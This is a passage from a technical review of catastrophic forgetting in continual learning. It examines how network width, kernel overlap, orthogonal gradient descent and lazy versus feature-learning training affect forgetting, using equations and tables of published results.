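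Widening the network would help if it made $c$ smaller, but $c$ need not vanish even at infinite width. Suppose the hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In the infinitely wide version of the one-layer network, two inputs of equal length at an angle $\theta$ have

$$c=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The table gives the resulting squared error on task 1 after training on task 2, again with outputs that start at zero.

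| Angle between inputs | $c$ at infinite width | Task 1 error, labels 1 and 1 | Task 1 error, labels 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.011 | 2.745 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.057 | 0.960 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.047 | 0.176 |
| 120° | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

When the inputs are perpendicular, a linear model would forget nothing, but the ReLU network still forgets because its activations are never negative and many units respond to both inputs. With $n$ units, $c$ varies randomly around the value in the table by order $1/\sqrt n$. Widening the network removes this variation but not the average overlap. In the linear models of the earlier sections, by contrast, extra features could move the tasks' inputs apart.

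### Overlap between whole tasks

The kernel also explains when gradients are perpendicular. Let $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x')$ be the network's errors, its output minus the label, on examples of the two tasks. For squared loss, the inner product of the tasks' gradients is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_1\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_2=\sum_{x,\,x'}e_1(x)\,K(x,x')\,e_2(x').$$

The sum can be small because the kernel between the tasks is small, the errors are small, or the terms cancel. Graldi and colleagues use the same sum to calculate how fast task 1's loss rises during training on task 2. Their equation also holds when the network's features change, as long as $K$ is updated as they do.

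For lazy networks with many examples, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) derived a bound in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. They define forgetting as the summed squared change in the outputs on the old task. With one later task and no weight penalty, it is at most

$$\sigma_1^2\,\cos^2\theta\;\|\Delta w\|^2,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $\Phi_1$ and $\theta$ is the smallest principal angle between the spans of the two tasks' gradients. For several later tasks they add up one such term per task, but this needs an extra factor equal to the number of later tasks, since successive changes can reinforce each other.

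In the one-layer network, widening raises $\sigma_1^2$ and lowers $\|\Delta w\|^2$ by the same factor, so the bound improves only if $\theta$ grows. Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as tasks become more aligned, but this depends on the new task still requiring the same amount of correction, and a task identical to the old one would require less.

In an experiment on 15 rotations of MNIST, training methods that produced a smaller maximum overlap between the first and last tasks also lost less accuracy on the first task. This supports the idea that overlap contributes to forgetting, but the experiment compared training methods rather than network widths.

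Width reduces the kernel between tasks when each task has its own output head. Karakida and Akaho (2021) point out in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* that the kernel between two different outputs vanishes at infinite width. Training through head 2 changes the hidden layers in directions that depend on head 2's random weights. Those weights are unrelated to head 1's, so the effects of these changes on head 1 cancel out across many units.

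An infinitely wide lazy network with separate heads would therefore forget nothing. The widest Split CIFAR-100 network had separate heads but still lost 29 points per earlier task, so it was probably far from this limit. The rotated-digit tasks share one head, so this result does not apply to them.

### Forgetting at infinite width

Karakida and Akaho also calculated how much an infinitely wide network with a shared output forgets on average. Both tasks draw inputs from the same distribution, but the functions to be learned have a correlation $\rho$. With plenty of noiseless data, the network learns task 1 almost perfectly and then replaces that function with task 2's. Its error on task 1 becomes the squared distance between the two functions, which is

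$$2(1-\rho)$$

times the error of a model that always outputs zero. At $\rho=0.9$ the error returns to 20% of that level, at $\rho=0.5$ to 100%, and at $\rho=0$ to 200%. No amount of width prevents this, because the same inputs now require different outputs. Networks with layers of 4,000 units, trained on 100 examples per task, closely followed the theory's predictions for that sample size.

Lazy networks can forget even when both tasks have the same target function. If the tasks have equal numbers of noiseless examples, training on the second always reduces the average error. But if the first task has far more examples, training on the second increases the error, because the network fits the few new examples exactly and these corrections also disturb its predictions elsewhere. Karakida and Akaho saw a similar pattern in ordinary networks, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, when much smaller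 tasks followed a first task of 10,000 images.

### Changing the gradients without changing the width

The three measurements from the width experiments change together as the network grows, so the experiments don't establish which one reduces forgetting, or whether any does. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe the three as hypotheses and call the link between width and forgetting a correlation. They also mention earlier experiments in which learning-rate decay, smaller batches or dropout reduced both weight movement and forgetting, but those changes affect many other aspects of training.

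Orthogonal gradient descent is a more direct test, because it makes updates perpendicular in a network of fixed size. It stores $\nabla f(x)$ for examples from earlier tasks and removes the part of each new update that lies along the stored gradients. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that a lazy network trained this way keeps exactly the same outputs on all stored examples, however many tasks follow. This is because the total weight change satisfies $\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta w=0$ for each stored example, and in a lazy network that product is the whole change in the output. Their error bound for plain gradient descent has an extra term for each later task, equal to the squared length of $K_{12}K_{22}^{-1}(y_2-f(x_2))$.

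The method also works reasonably well in ordinary networks. In experiments by Doan and colleagues, it cut average forgetting from 29.6 to 16.5 points on Rotated MNIST, from 14.9 to 9.7 on Permuted MNIST and from 22.7 to 8.3 on Split CIFAR-100. Final average accuracy rose on all three, so the networks didn't retain old tasks simply by failing to learn new ones. This is good evidence that perpendicular updates reduce forgetting, but it doesn't show that wider networks forget less for the same reason. A later section covers experiments that come closer to testing that by varying laziness at a fixed width.

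The guarantee depends on gradients staying constant, which Bennani and colleagues tested in two ways. They first widened the hidden layers and found that networks trained with the method lost less training accuracy on the stored examples, as the theory predicts. They then compared the original method with a version that recomputes stored gradients after every task, using datasets that included CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

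| Benchmark | Parameters per training example | Forgetting, original gradients (points) | Forgetting, recomputed gradients (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB-200 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients helped only in the two least overparameterised cases. Bennani and colleagues attribute this to gradients changing less in more overparameterised networks, but the benchmarks also differ in their images and architectures. On CUB-200, where the assumption of constant gradients should hold best, forgetting was still 13 points. The guarantee covers only stored training examples, while forgetting was measured on test images.

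## How wide must a network be, and does the benefit level off?

No experiment described so far has found a width at which forgetting stops, and the width at which extra units stop helping varies between datasets. On rotated digits, forgetting fell by about one point each time the hidden layer doubled in width, from 32 units to 32,768. On rotated pictures of clothing, the same widening barely reduced forgetting. Theory doesn't yet provide a practical target width. One explicit guarantee for neural networks requires more than a billion units even for a tiny problem.

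### A bound based on how far the weights move

In *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024), Guha and Lakshman start from the observation that wider networks move their weights relatively less, and derive a limit on how much the outputs for old inputs can change. Let every hidden layer have $W$ units, and let $A_l$ be the weight matrix of layer $l$. They assume that training on one more task changes each layer by at most

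$$\frac{\|A_l^{\text{after}}-A_l^{\text{before}}\|_F}{\|A_l^{\text{before}}\|_2}\le \gamma W^{-\beta},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the data. The numerator is the square root of the summed squared weight changes, and the denominator is the most that the layer can stretch a vector.

The proof has three steps. It first counts the units that successive tasks share, because the theory lets each task use a random fraction $\alpha$ of them. On average two tasks share $\alpha^2W$ units per layer, which in an ordinary network, with $\alpha=1$, means all of them. The next step applies the assumption to the shared units and adds up the changes over the later tasks. The last step follows these changes through the network. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations that enter a layer before and after the later training, and $A$ and $A'$ are its weights, then

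$$A'h'-Ah=A'(h'-h)+(A'-A)h.$$

The first part passes on the error from earlier layers, and the second adds the layer's own change. Repeating this for all $L$ layers of an ordinary network gives

$$\|f_{t'}(x)-f_t(x)\|\le C\,(t'-t)\,L\,2^L\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|A_l\|_2\Big)\gamma W^{-\beta}.$$

Here $f_t$ is the network after task $t$, $f_{t'}$ is the network after a later task $t'$, and $C$ depends mainly on the length of the inputs.

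If nothing else in the bound changes, doubling the width reduces the bound by the same proportion every time, about 19% for $\beta=0.311$. Each doubling needs twice as many new units as the one before, so each added unit reduces the bound by less. The bound keeps falling toward zero as width grows, so a plateau in measured forgetting would not confirm it.

Guha and Lakshman found empirically that weights move less in wider networks, but they did not prove it and list this as a limitation. The effect of width also depends on the parameterisation. Graldi and colleagues found that width reduced forgetting under the default parameterisation but not under one that keeps feature learning equally strong at every width.

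The layer norms in the bound can cancel the benefit. Under a common initialisation, the first layer's norm grows as $\sqrt W$ once the layer is much wider than the input, so the bound grows as $W^{1/2-\beta}$ when $\beta$ is below 1/2. In the lazy one-layer network of the previous section, $\beta=1/2$ and the bound doesn't depend on width, which agrees with the exact calculation there. Guha and Lakshman note that the norms may grow with width and give a second bound that replaces them with measures of the network's stability to noise, but they don't measure how those quantities change with width.

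### Testing widths up to 65,536

To look for diminishing returns from width, Guha and Lakshman trained networks with one hidden layer on five rotations of each dataset, from 0 to 90 degrees. They trained on each task for five epochs with stochastic gradient descent and kept all other settings fixed as they changed the width.

| Width | Forgetting, Rotated MNIST (points) | Change from previous width | Forgetting, Rotated Fashion MNIST (points) |
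|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.7 | – | 46.0 |
| 64 | 36.0 | −1.7 | 46.0 |
| 128 | 35.0 | −1.0 | 46.0 |
| 256 | 34.2 | −0.8 | 45.9 |
| 512 | 33.2 | −1.0 | 45.6 |
| 1,024 | 32.6 | −0.6 | 45.3 |
| 2,048 | 31.2 | −1.4 | 44.8 |
| 4,096 | 30.2 | −1.0 | 44.9 |
| 8,192 | 28.9 | −1.3 | 44.5 |
| 16,384 | 27.9 | −1.0 | 44.3 |
| 32,768 | 26.6 | −1.3 | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 26.7 | +0.1 | 44.6 |

They conclude that forgetting gradually levels off after a width of 1,024. The digit results don't support this if we count by doublings. Forgetting fell by 5.1 points over the five doublings from 32 to 1,024 units, and by 6.0 points over the next five. Only the last doubling brought no improvement, and without any reported variation between runs, we can't tell whether that marks a plateau.

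The benefit of each added unit shrinks from the start. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 units reduced forgetting by 1.7 points, while doubling it from 16,384 to 32,768 reduced forgetting by 1.3. At the average rate of 1.1 points per doubling, halving the narrowest network's forgetting would take about 17 doublings, to a width of roughly 4 million units, if the trend continued that far.

In the clothing results, by contrast, forgetting hardly changed up to 256 units, fell by 1.6 points between 256 and 16,384, and then stopped falling. Learning accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.5% over the whole range, so the wider networks mainly learned each task better.

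On both datasets, forgetting falls much less with width than the theoretical bound does. For the digits, the measured weight movements fit $\beta=0.311$, so widening from 32 to 65,536 units should cut the bound by about 91% if the layer norms stay fixed, but forgetting fell by only 29%. For the clothing, $\beta=0.12$ implies a 60% fall in the bound, compared with a measured 3% fall in forgetting. Fitting the same kind of power law to forgetting itself, using the two ends of the width range, gives exponents of only about 0.045 for the digits and 0.004 for the clothing.

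One reason for the gap is that the bound applies to outputs, not accuracy. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 3 and the runner-up a score of 1. An output change must have a length of at least about 1.4 to reverse that order, so shrinking a change that is already shorter does not help accuracy. Shrinking a very large change may not help either, if it remains large enough to reverse the order.

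The fitted constants also give reason to doubt that weight movement predicts forgetting. At a width of 32, they imply that a layer's relative movement is about 0.004 on the digits and 1.6 on the clothing, yet forgetting differs by only 8 points between the two datasets. Either relative movement is a poor predictor of forgetting across datasets, or one of the published constants is wrong.

Guha and Lakshman appear to average forgetting over all five tasks, including the last, which the network has had no chance to forget. The evidence is that average accuracy in the WideResNet results below almost exactly equals learning accuracy minus average forgetting. Averaging over only the four earlier tasks would raise the digit figures by about a quarter, to roughly 47 points at the narrowest width and 33 at the widest, so comparisons with other studies need some care.

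Relative changes avoid this problem. As width increased from 32 to 2,048 units, forgetting fell by 17% here and by 28% in the rotated-digit experiment of Mirzadeh and colleagues. Their networks had a second hidden layer, and tuning the settings for each width may have helped the wide ones.

### House numbers, traffic signs and convolutional networks

Guha and Lakshman repeated the experiment on rotated versions of SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They also trained WideResNets, multiplying their width by up to 20. The last column of the table is again a rough forgetting rate.

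| Dataset and network | Widths compared | Forgetting (points) | Learning accuracy (%) | Forgetting ÷ learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, one hidden layer | 32 and 65,536 | 44.8 → 43.7 | 69.8 → 73.4 | 64% → 60% |
| SVHN, two hidden layers | 32 and 32,768 | 42.4 → 45.1 | 69.9 → 80.5 | 61% → 56% |
| SVHN, three hidden layers | 32 and 32,768 | 42.5 → 43.0 | 68.3 → 80.0 | 62% → 54% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | ×1 and ×20 | 43.8 → 40.1 | 92.6 → 90.7 | 47% → 44% |
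| GTSRB, one hidden layer | 32 and 65,536 | 31.2 → 23.8 | 72.4 → 74.3 | 43% → 32% |
| GTSRB, two hidden layers | 32 and 32,768 | 35.8 → 30.8 | 70.6 → 75.9 | 51% → 41% |
| GTSRB, three hidden layers | 32 and 32,768 | 33.8 → 33.9 | 66.6 → 75.8 | 51% → 45% |
| GTSRB, WideResNet | ×1 and ×20 | 45.6 → 40.9 | 89.4 → 94.0 | 51% → 44% |

On SVHN, forgetting rose with width in the networks with two and three hidden layers. Guha and Lakshman take this as evidence that extra width does not always help. But the wide networks were also 11 or 12 points more accurate on each task after learning it, so they had more accuracy to lose, and they lost a smaller share of it than the narrow ones did. The rise in the three-layer networks was only 0.5 points, which is too small to mean much. In the one-layer SVHN networks, forgetting rose from 44.8 points at a width of 16,384 to 48.4 at 32,768, then fell to 43.7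 at 65,536.

The benefit of width levelled off most clearly in the one-layer networks trained on traffic signs. Their forgetting fell by 4.4 points over the first two doublings of width, to 128 units, and by only 3.0 points over the next nine doublings.

The WideResNet results are less clear. On traffic signs, forgetting fell from 45.6 points to 39.1 at 15 times the original width, then rose to 40.9 at 20 times. On house numbers, forgetting stayed between 42 and 44 points up to 15 times the width, then fell to 40.1 with the final increase in width. This was the largest improvement, so the benefit did not level off, although learning accuracy also fell by 2 points at that step, which may explain part of the improvement.

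Guha and Lakshman also repeated the digit and clothing experiments with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They report the same trend of diminishing returns, but their figures show little trend. On the digits, forgetting was lowest at 512 units (39.3 points) and highest at 16,384 (44.7). On the clothing, it varied between 50 and 54 points without a clear direction. Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size, so it may remove some of the shrinkage in weight movement that the theory relies on.

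### Forgetting later instead of less

The bound on output changes grows without limit as more tasks follow, but a network can't lose more than it has learned. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, use the same assumption about weight movement to derive a bound that eventually stops growing. They compare a hidden layer's activations on an old task before and after later training, and first apply whatever linear transformation brings the two sets closest together. The remaining difference is at most proportional to

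$$\frac{\omega^2+\omega}{\omega^2+1},$$

where $\omega$ is the relative shift in the activations of the layer below. When $\omega$ is small, this is close to $\omega$ itself, so halving the shift roughly halves the bound. When $\omega$ is large, the expression stays close to 1, and halving the shift makes almost no difference.

Kim and colleagues assume that $\omega$ grows in proportion to the number of later tasks. Extra width slows that growth but doesn't appear explicitly in the expression for the final level of forgetting. With $\beta=0.311$, quadrupling the width would stretch the curve by a factor of about 1.5, so the wider network would take about 15 tasks to reach the level of forgetting that the narrow one reached after 10. In this account, a wider network could forget much less over a short sequence but end up close to the narrow one over a long sequence.

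To test this, they divided CIFAR-100 into 50 tasks of two classes. After each task, they trained a new linear classifier on the network's hidden features to see how much information about the first task remained. In a ResNet with eight channels, the loss of information in the last block peaked after about 10 further tasks, and networks with more channels peaked later. The timing is approximate because they located each peak by fitting a smooth curve to noisy measurements. The results support the idea that extra width delays the peak, but they don't establish that wide and narrow networks end at the same level of information loss.

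### A width that guarantees little forgetting

*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2025, revised 2026) includes the number of examples and the length of training in the bound. Each task has four clusters of points in $d$ dimensions. The clusters centred on $\pm\mu_+$ are labelled 1, and those centred on $\pm\mu_-$ are labelled −1. This is a version of the XOR problem, which no linear classifier can solve. The centres have length about $1/\sqrt d$, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are perpendicular to each other and to the centres of every other task.

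The network has $m$ hidden units with a quadratic activation:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\frac{(w_i\cdot x)^2}{2}.$$

Training changes the weights $w_i$ but keeps each $a_i$ fixed at 1 or −1. The loss is $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$. Its slope is constant until $yf(x)$ reaches 1, which is about where training stops. Each task has $n$ examples and $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$.

In an infinitely wide network, training on task $j$ adds

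$$\eta T\,x^\top A_j x,\qquad A_j=\frac1n\sum_{v=1}^{n}y_vx_vx_v^\top$$

to the output on any input $x$, where the sum runs over task $j$'s examples. For one of the task's own examples, this is about $\eta T\,y/(2d^2)$, so $\eta T$ has to be of order $d^2$ for the network to learn the task. For an example from an earlier task, the addition would be zero if there were no noise and unlimited data, because the tasks' centres are perpendicular.

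With noise, finite data and finite width, the rise in task $k$'s training loss after all $K$ tasks is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d\sqrt n}+\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}+\frac{\eta^2T^2K^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

The first term comes from chance correlations in the later tasks' examples, and it shrinks as those tasks get more data. The second, where polylog stands for a power of $\log d$, comes from noise in the examples. Neither more data nor more width reduces it, but it is small under the model's assumption of low noise. The third measures how far a finite network departs from its linear approximation. The weights can move a distance of order $\eta TK$ over the sequence, and the approximation error is about the square of that distance, divided by $\sqrt m$.

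Only the third term depends on width, so the bound levels off as width grows, at a value set by the amount of data and noise. With $\eta T=d^2$, the third term is $d^4K^2/\sqrt m$, which drops to 1 only when $m$ reaches $d^8K^4$. Similarly, the first term drops to 1 only when $n$ reaches $d^2K$ examples per task.

For two tasks in ten dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give 200 examples per task and 1.6 billion hidden units, with 16 billion adjustable weights. At 10,000 units, the third term is 400, compared with a loss of 1 for a network that always outputs zero. For a single task, Taheri and colleagues prove that a width of order $d^4$ is enough, or 10,000 units here.

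Training for less time lowers this bound far more than widening the network does. Halving $\eta T$ divides the third term by four, while achieving the same reduction through width alone would take 16 times as many units. But the network still has to train long enough to learn the task, so the theorem relies on stopping at about $\eta T=d^2$. Taheri and colleagues also show that, in the linear regime, penalising movement away from the previous task's weights has the same effect as using a smaller step size. Such a penalty therefore doesn't fundamentally reduce the width or data that their theorem requires.

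Keeping test loss close to training loss requires much less width. The gap between the two on task $k$, after all the tasks, is at most of order

$$\frac{\eta T}{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta T(K-k+1)}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

For the first task in the same example, the exponential factor falls from about 560 at 1,000 units to 2.7 at 40,000. But low test loss also requires low training loss, so the guarantee for new examples still needs a width of order $d^8K^4$ to keep the network close to its linear approximation.

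### Much smaller widths in practice

Extra width stops helping far below the width the theorem requires. Taheri and colleagues trained quadratic networks with 100 to 10,000 units on three XOR tasks in 75 dimensions, with 5,000 examples per task. Wider networks generally forgot less, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 units made almost no difference. The theorem's formula, $d^8K^4$, gives about $8\times10^{16}$ units for this problem. Networks with a smoother activation (GELU) and logistic loss showed a similar pattern over six tasks, and even the widest network still forgot.

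The other experiments suggest that more data and early stopping reduce forgetting. With 1,000 units and 50 dimensions, doubling the number of examples per task from 2,500 to 5,000 almost eliminated forgetting in test error. In a sequence of six tasks, doubling the number of training steps lowered the loss on task 1 just after learning it, but raised the loss on that task at the end of the sequence.

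More data for later tasks also reduced forgetting when the first task's data stayed fixed. Lin and colleagues' regression model implies that more data increases forgetting when tasks have conflicting solutions, because training to convergence on more examples overwrites the weights along more directions. In the XOR model, the tasks don't conflict and training stops early, so extra examples mostly average out the noise.

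The same benefit from extra data appeared when networks learned to tell 0 from 1 using 50 images of handwritten digits, then 2 from 3 using a varying number. It appeared only partly in small transformers trained on artificial data. In the larger of two models, adding examples to the second task reduced forgetting up to about 250 examples, then increased it.

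## Does the benefit survive long training and feature learning?

In deep image networks, the benefit of width can disappear when training on each task continues for long enough. In 2023, Wenger and colleagues found that wider ten-layer networks forgot less than narrower ones after five epochs of training per task, but not after fifty. In 2025, Graldi and colleagues proposed that width reduces forgetting only when it makes training lazier, meaning that the network's features change less, and that long training counteracts this by letting them change more. They give fairly strong evidence that feature learning increases forgetting on small image benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it explains the fifty-epoch result. The laziest networks also learn each task poorly.

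### Five epochs or fifty

Wenger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on rotated digits and WideResNet-10 on photographs, repeating every run with five random seeds. Mirzadeh and colleagues used the same WideResNet-10 network in their Split CIFAR-100 experiment. The update counts below are calculated from the batch sizes Wenger and colleagues used.

| Network and benchmark | Tasks | Epochs per task | Weight updates per task |
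|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, Rotated MNIST | 9 rotations, 0 to 180 degrees | 5 | About 9,400 |
| WideResNet-10, Split CIFAR-10 | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 5 or 50 | About 400 or 4,000 |
| WideResNet-10, Split CIFAR-100 | 20 tasks of 5 classes | 5 or 50 | About 100 or 1,000 |
| WideResNet-10, Split TinyImageNet | 20 tasks of 10 classes | 5 or 50 | About 200 or 2,000 |

In the two-layer networks, average forgetting fell steadily with width, although the widths were orders of magnitude larger than those in common use. The WideResNets showed a weaker version of the same trend after five epochs, but after fifty epochs forgetting no longer fell with width. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the values are less precise than those from earlier experiments.

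The two-layer networks trained for only five epochs, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would remove their benefit too. They received more updates than any of the WideResNets, but with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller.

Wenger and colleagues explain the fifty-epoch result by saying that practical networks are not wide enough to train lazily. That fits the large weight movements they measured in the WideResNets. Their test of a condition from a theorem about fast training also supports this explanation. The condition requires the gradients of the network's outputs to stay nearly constant within the distance the weights may travel. A two-layer network learning just 16 examples failed the test even with 10 million hidden units, and WideResNet-10 missed the required value by many orders of magnitude. But the condition is strict, and a network could fail it while still training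 fairly lazily.

### How poor learning can make forgetting look small

After five epochs, the wider WideResNets had learned each task less well than the narrow ones. Wenger and colleagues argue that this accounts for most of the wider networks' apparent advantage in forgetting, because a network that never reaches high accuracy has less to lose.

Suppose a narrow network reaches 80% accuracy on a task and later falls to 48%, while a wide one reaches 70% and falls to 42%. The wide network forgets 28 points and the narrow one 32, but both lose 40% of the accuracy they first reached. If longer training takes the wide network to 90% and it again loses 40% of that, its forgetting rises to 36 points, even though its ability to retain a task hasn't changed.

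*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) describes a similar problem in comparing a network's outputs with its hidden features. Forgetting seems greater in the outputs when it is measured as an absolute drop, but a relative measure can lead to a different conclusion.

The argument applies much better to the five-epoch runs of Wenger and colleagues than to the original width experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues. In the latter's Split CIFAR-100 results, learning accuracy rose with width while forgetting fell, so poor learning can't explain the improvement. Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained for five epochs, but they used smaller batches, which gave about 400 updates per task compared with 100 in the Wenger runs. They also chose the training settings separately for each network.

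The fifty-epoch runs are a more serious challenge. They agree with the earlier null result of Ramasesh and colleagues, which also came after long training. A small benefit is still possible, because Wenger and colleagues measured forgetting in accuracy points. If a wide network starts at a higher accuracy and loses the same number of points, it loses a smaller share of its accuracy.

### Two rules for widening a network

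Graldi and colleagues compare two parameterisations, which are rules for how the initial weights, output scale and learning rate change as a network gets wider. Wide networks train lazily under the neural tangent parameterisation, while the maximal update parameterisation keeps the amount of feature learning the same at every width.

For a network with $D$ inputs and one hidden layer of $N$ units, both have the form

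$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\varphi(h_j),\qquad h_j=\frac{u_j\cdot x}{\sqrt D},$$

where all weights start at random values with variance 1 and the learning rate is $\eta_0\gamma^2$. They differ only in $\gamma$.

| | Neural tangent | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|
| Output divisor $\gamma$ | $1$ | $\gamma_0\sqrt N$ |
| Learning rate | $\eta_0$ | $\eta_0\gamma_0^2N$ |
| Change in each hidden unit per step | Shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ | Proportional to $\gamma_0$ at every width |

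The last row follows from one step of gradient descent. If the network's output on an example $x'$ is too low by $\Delta$, the step changes unit $j$'s input on another example $x$ by

$$\eta_0\,\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt N}\,\Delta\,a_j\,\varphi'(h_j(x'))\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{D}.$$

The small changes in all $N$ hidden units add up in the output. To first order, the factors of $\gamma$ and $N$ then cancel, so the output moves at about the same speed under both rules. The rules differ in how much the hidden units have to change along the way. In the maximal update parameterisation, $\gamma_0$ sets this amount directly. Training becomes lazy as $\gamma_0$ approaches 0 and is rich, with strong feature learning, at $\gamma_0=1$.

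Graldi and colleagues tested both parameterisations on Split CIFAR-10, using a six-layer residual network with separate heads and five epochs per task. Under the neural tangent parameterisation, the forgetting rate fell as the network widened. Under the maximal update parameterisation with $\gamma_0=1$, widening the network did not reduce the forgetting rate, and the curves for the wider networks almost coincided.

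They scaled the two rules to coincide at a width of 64 with $\gamma_0=1$. A neural tangent network of width $N$ is then the same as a maximal update network of the same width with $\gamma_0=8/\sqrt N$, so widening it from 64 to 4,096 units also lowers $\gamma_0$ from 1 to 0.125. The neural tangent experiment therefore changed both the width and the amount of feature learning, while the maximal update experiment changed only the width. The comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from reduced feature learning.

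### Turning feature learning up and down

Changing the parameter $\gamma_0$ also varies feature learning at a fixed width. To measure how much features changed, Graldi and colleagues recorded the network's hidden activations on a task's images after training on that task, then compared them with its activations on the same images during later tasks. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of inner products between examples, so reordering the units does not affect it.

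At a width of 4,096, the features barely changed at low $\gamma_0$, but changed much more once $\gamma_0$ passed a threshold of roughly 0.1. The forgetting rate followed nearly the same curve. Across all tested widths and values of $\gamma_0$, networks whose features changed more also forgot more. Similar networks without shortcut connections gave similar results.

It is less clear that there is a real threshold. The learning rate grows with $\gamma_0^2$, and Graldi and colleagues suggest that this may be too fast in the rich regime, which could itself cause the sharp rise. Their theory gives another reason for caution. For an infinitely wide two-layer network without a nonlinearity, they show that forgetting at small $\gamma_0$ has the form

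$$F(\gamma_0)=F^{(0)}+\gamma_0^2F^{(2)}+\mathcal O(\gamma_0^3).$$

The lowest-order term in the effect of feature learning is proportional to $\gamma_0^2$, so it is 100 times smaller at $\gamma_0=0.1$ than at $\gamma_0=1$. Even smooth growth of this kind would look flat at first and then steep.

The forgetting rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it also makes lazy networks look somewhat better than they are on these two-class tasks. A network that falls to chance accuracy (50%) has a forgetting rate of 47% if it had reached 95%, but only 29% if it had reached 70%. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole rise in forgetting, because learning accuracy had already improved a good deal before forgetting started to climb.

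Graldi and colleagues also measured the curvature of the combined loss on all tasks so far. A given change in the weights raises the loss more where the loss curves sharply. The curvature was sharper in networks with higher $\gamma_0$, and it correlated with forgetting. They used a single batch of training data and describe the analysis as preliminary.

### The cost of laziness

When Graldi and colleagues trained networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, test error fell with greater width and with more feature learning. When networks learned tasks in sequence, however, very lazy ones forgot little but made many errors on each task just after learning it. Increasing feature learning ($\gamma_0$) from that level quickly improved learning with little extra forgetting. Once $\gamma_0$ passed about 0.1, forgetting rose sharply while learning improved only slightly.

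Final average accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 was therefore best near $\gamma_0=0.1$. In small two-layer networks on Permuted MNIST, the final average training loss was lowest near the same value. The best value was about the same at every width, so it should be possible to find it with less compute in a narrow network and then use it in a wide one. Above $\gamma_0\approx0.1$, extra width did not improve final accuracy.

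By the conversion above, a neural tangent network would reach $\gamma_0=0.1$ at a width of about 6,400. If the best value stays the same beyond the widths tested, widening the network further would make it lazier and lower its final accuracy, even if it also reduced forgetting.

Lazy networks may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Graldi and colleagues tuned the base learning rate on all the classes together at the width where the two rules coincide, which corresponds to $\gamma_0=1$. They then scaled it by a formula instead of retuning it for each $\gamma_0$. With more epochs or a better learning rate, the lazy networks might have learned more, though perhaps they would also have forgotten more.

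Lazy training doesn't eliminate forgetting either. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives exact learning curves for deep linear networks and finds that later tasks can overwrite earlier ones at any setting of the parameter that controls how lazy or rich training is. This agrees with Karakida and Akaho's finding that infinitely wide lazy networks forget a great deal when two tasks require different outputs for the same inputs.

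### How forgetting grows during the next task

Graldi and colleagues calculate the speed of forgetting from the kernel sum introduced earlier. Let $\Delta(x)$ be an example's label minus the network's output. For squared loss and very small training steps, task 1's loss changes during training on task 2 at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_1}{dt}=-\sum_{x_1,\,x_2}\Delta(x_1)\,K_t(x_1,x_2)\,\Delta(x_2),$$

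where $x_1$ and $x_2$ run over the two tasks' training examples, and $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel at time $t$. Forgetting grows when the errors on the two tasks have opposite signs and the kernel between them is positive. For example, if the output on an old image is already too low and the new task requires a lower output on a similar image, the next step makes the old error worse.

With one example per task, the lazy case has a simple solution. Take a fixed kernel equal to 1 within each task and $c$ between them, no error on task 1 at the start, and an error of $D$ on task 2. Then

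$$\Delta(x_2)=De^{-t},\qquad \Delta(x_1)=-cD(1-e^{-t}),\qquad \mathcal L_1=\tfrac12c^2D^2(1-e^{-t})^2.$$

If training has removed a fraction $q$ of the error on task 2, forgetting has reached a fraction $q^2$ of its final value. Forgetting is at 25% of its final value when half the error is gone, and at 81% when nine tenths is gone. Stopping early therefore reduces forgetting even in a network whose features never change. Once the network fits task 2 exactly, further training causes no more forgetting. With the usual classification loss, however, training keeps changing the weights because the loss never quite reaches zero.

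In a rich network, the kernel also changes with the features. Graldi and colleagues found that features became more aligned with a task's labels while the network trained on that task, and less aligned while it trained on the others.

Information about the old task may survive this reorganisation even if the outputs no longer use it correctly. Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other, and fitted a new linear classifier to the hidden activations to classify the first half.

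| Network | Before task 2 (%) | After task 2 (%) | New classifier (%) | Classifier on an untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9 | 47.5 | 80.2 | 44.7 |
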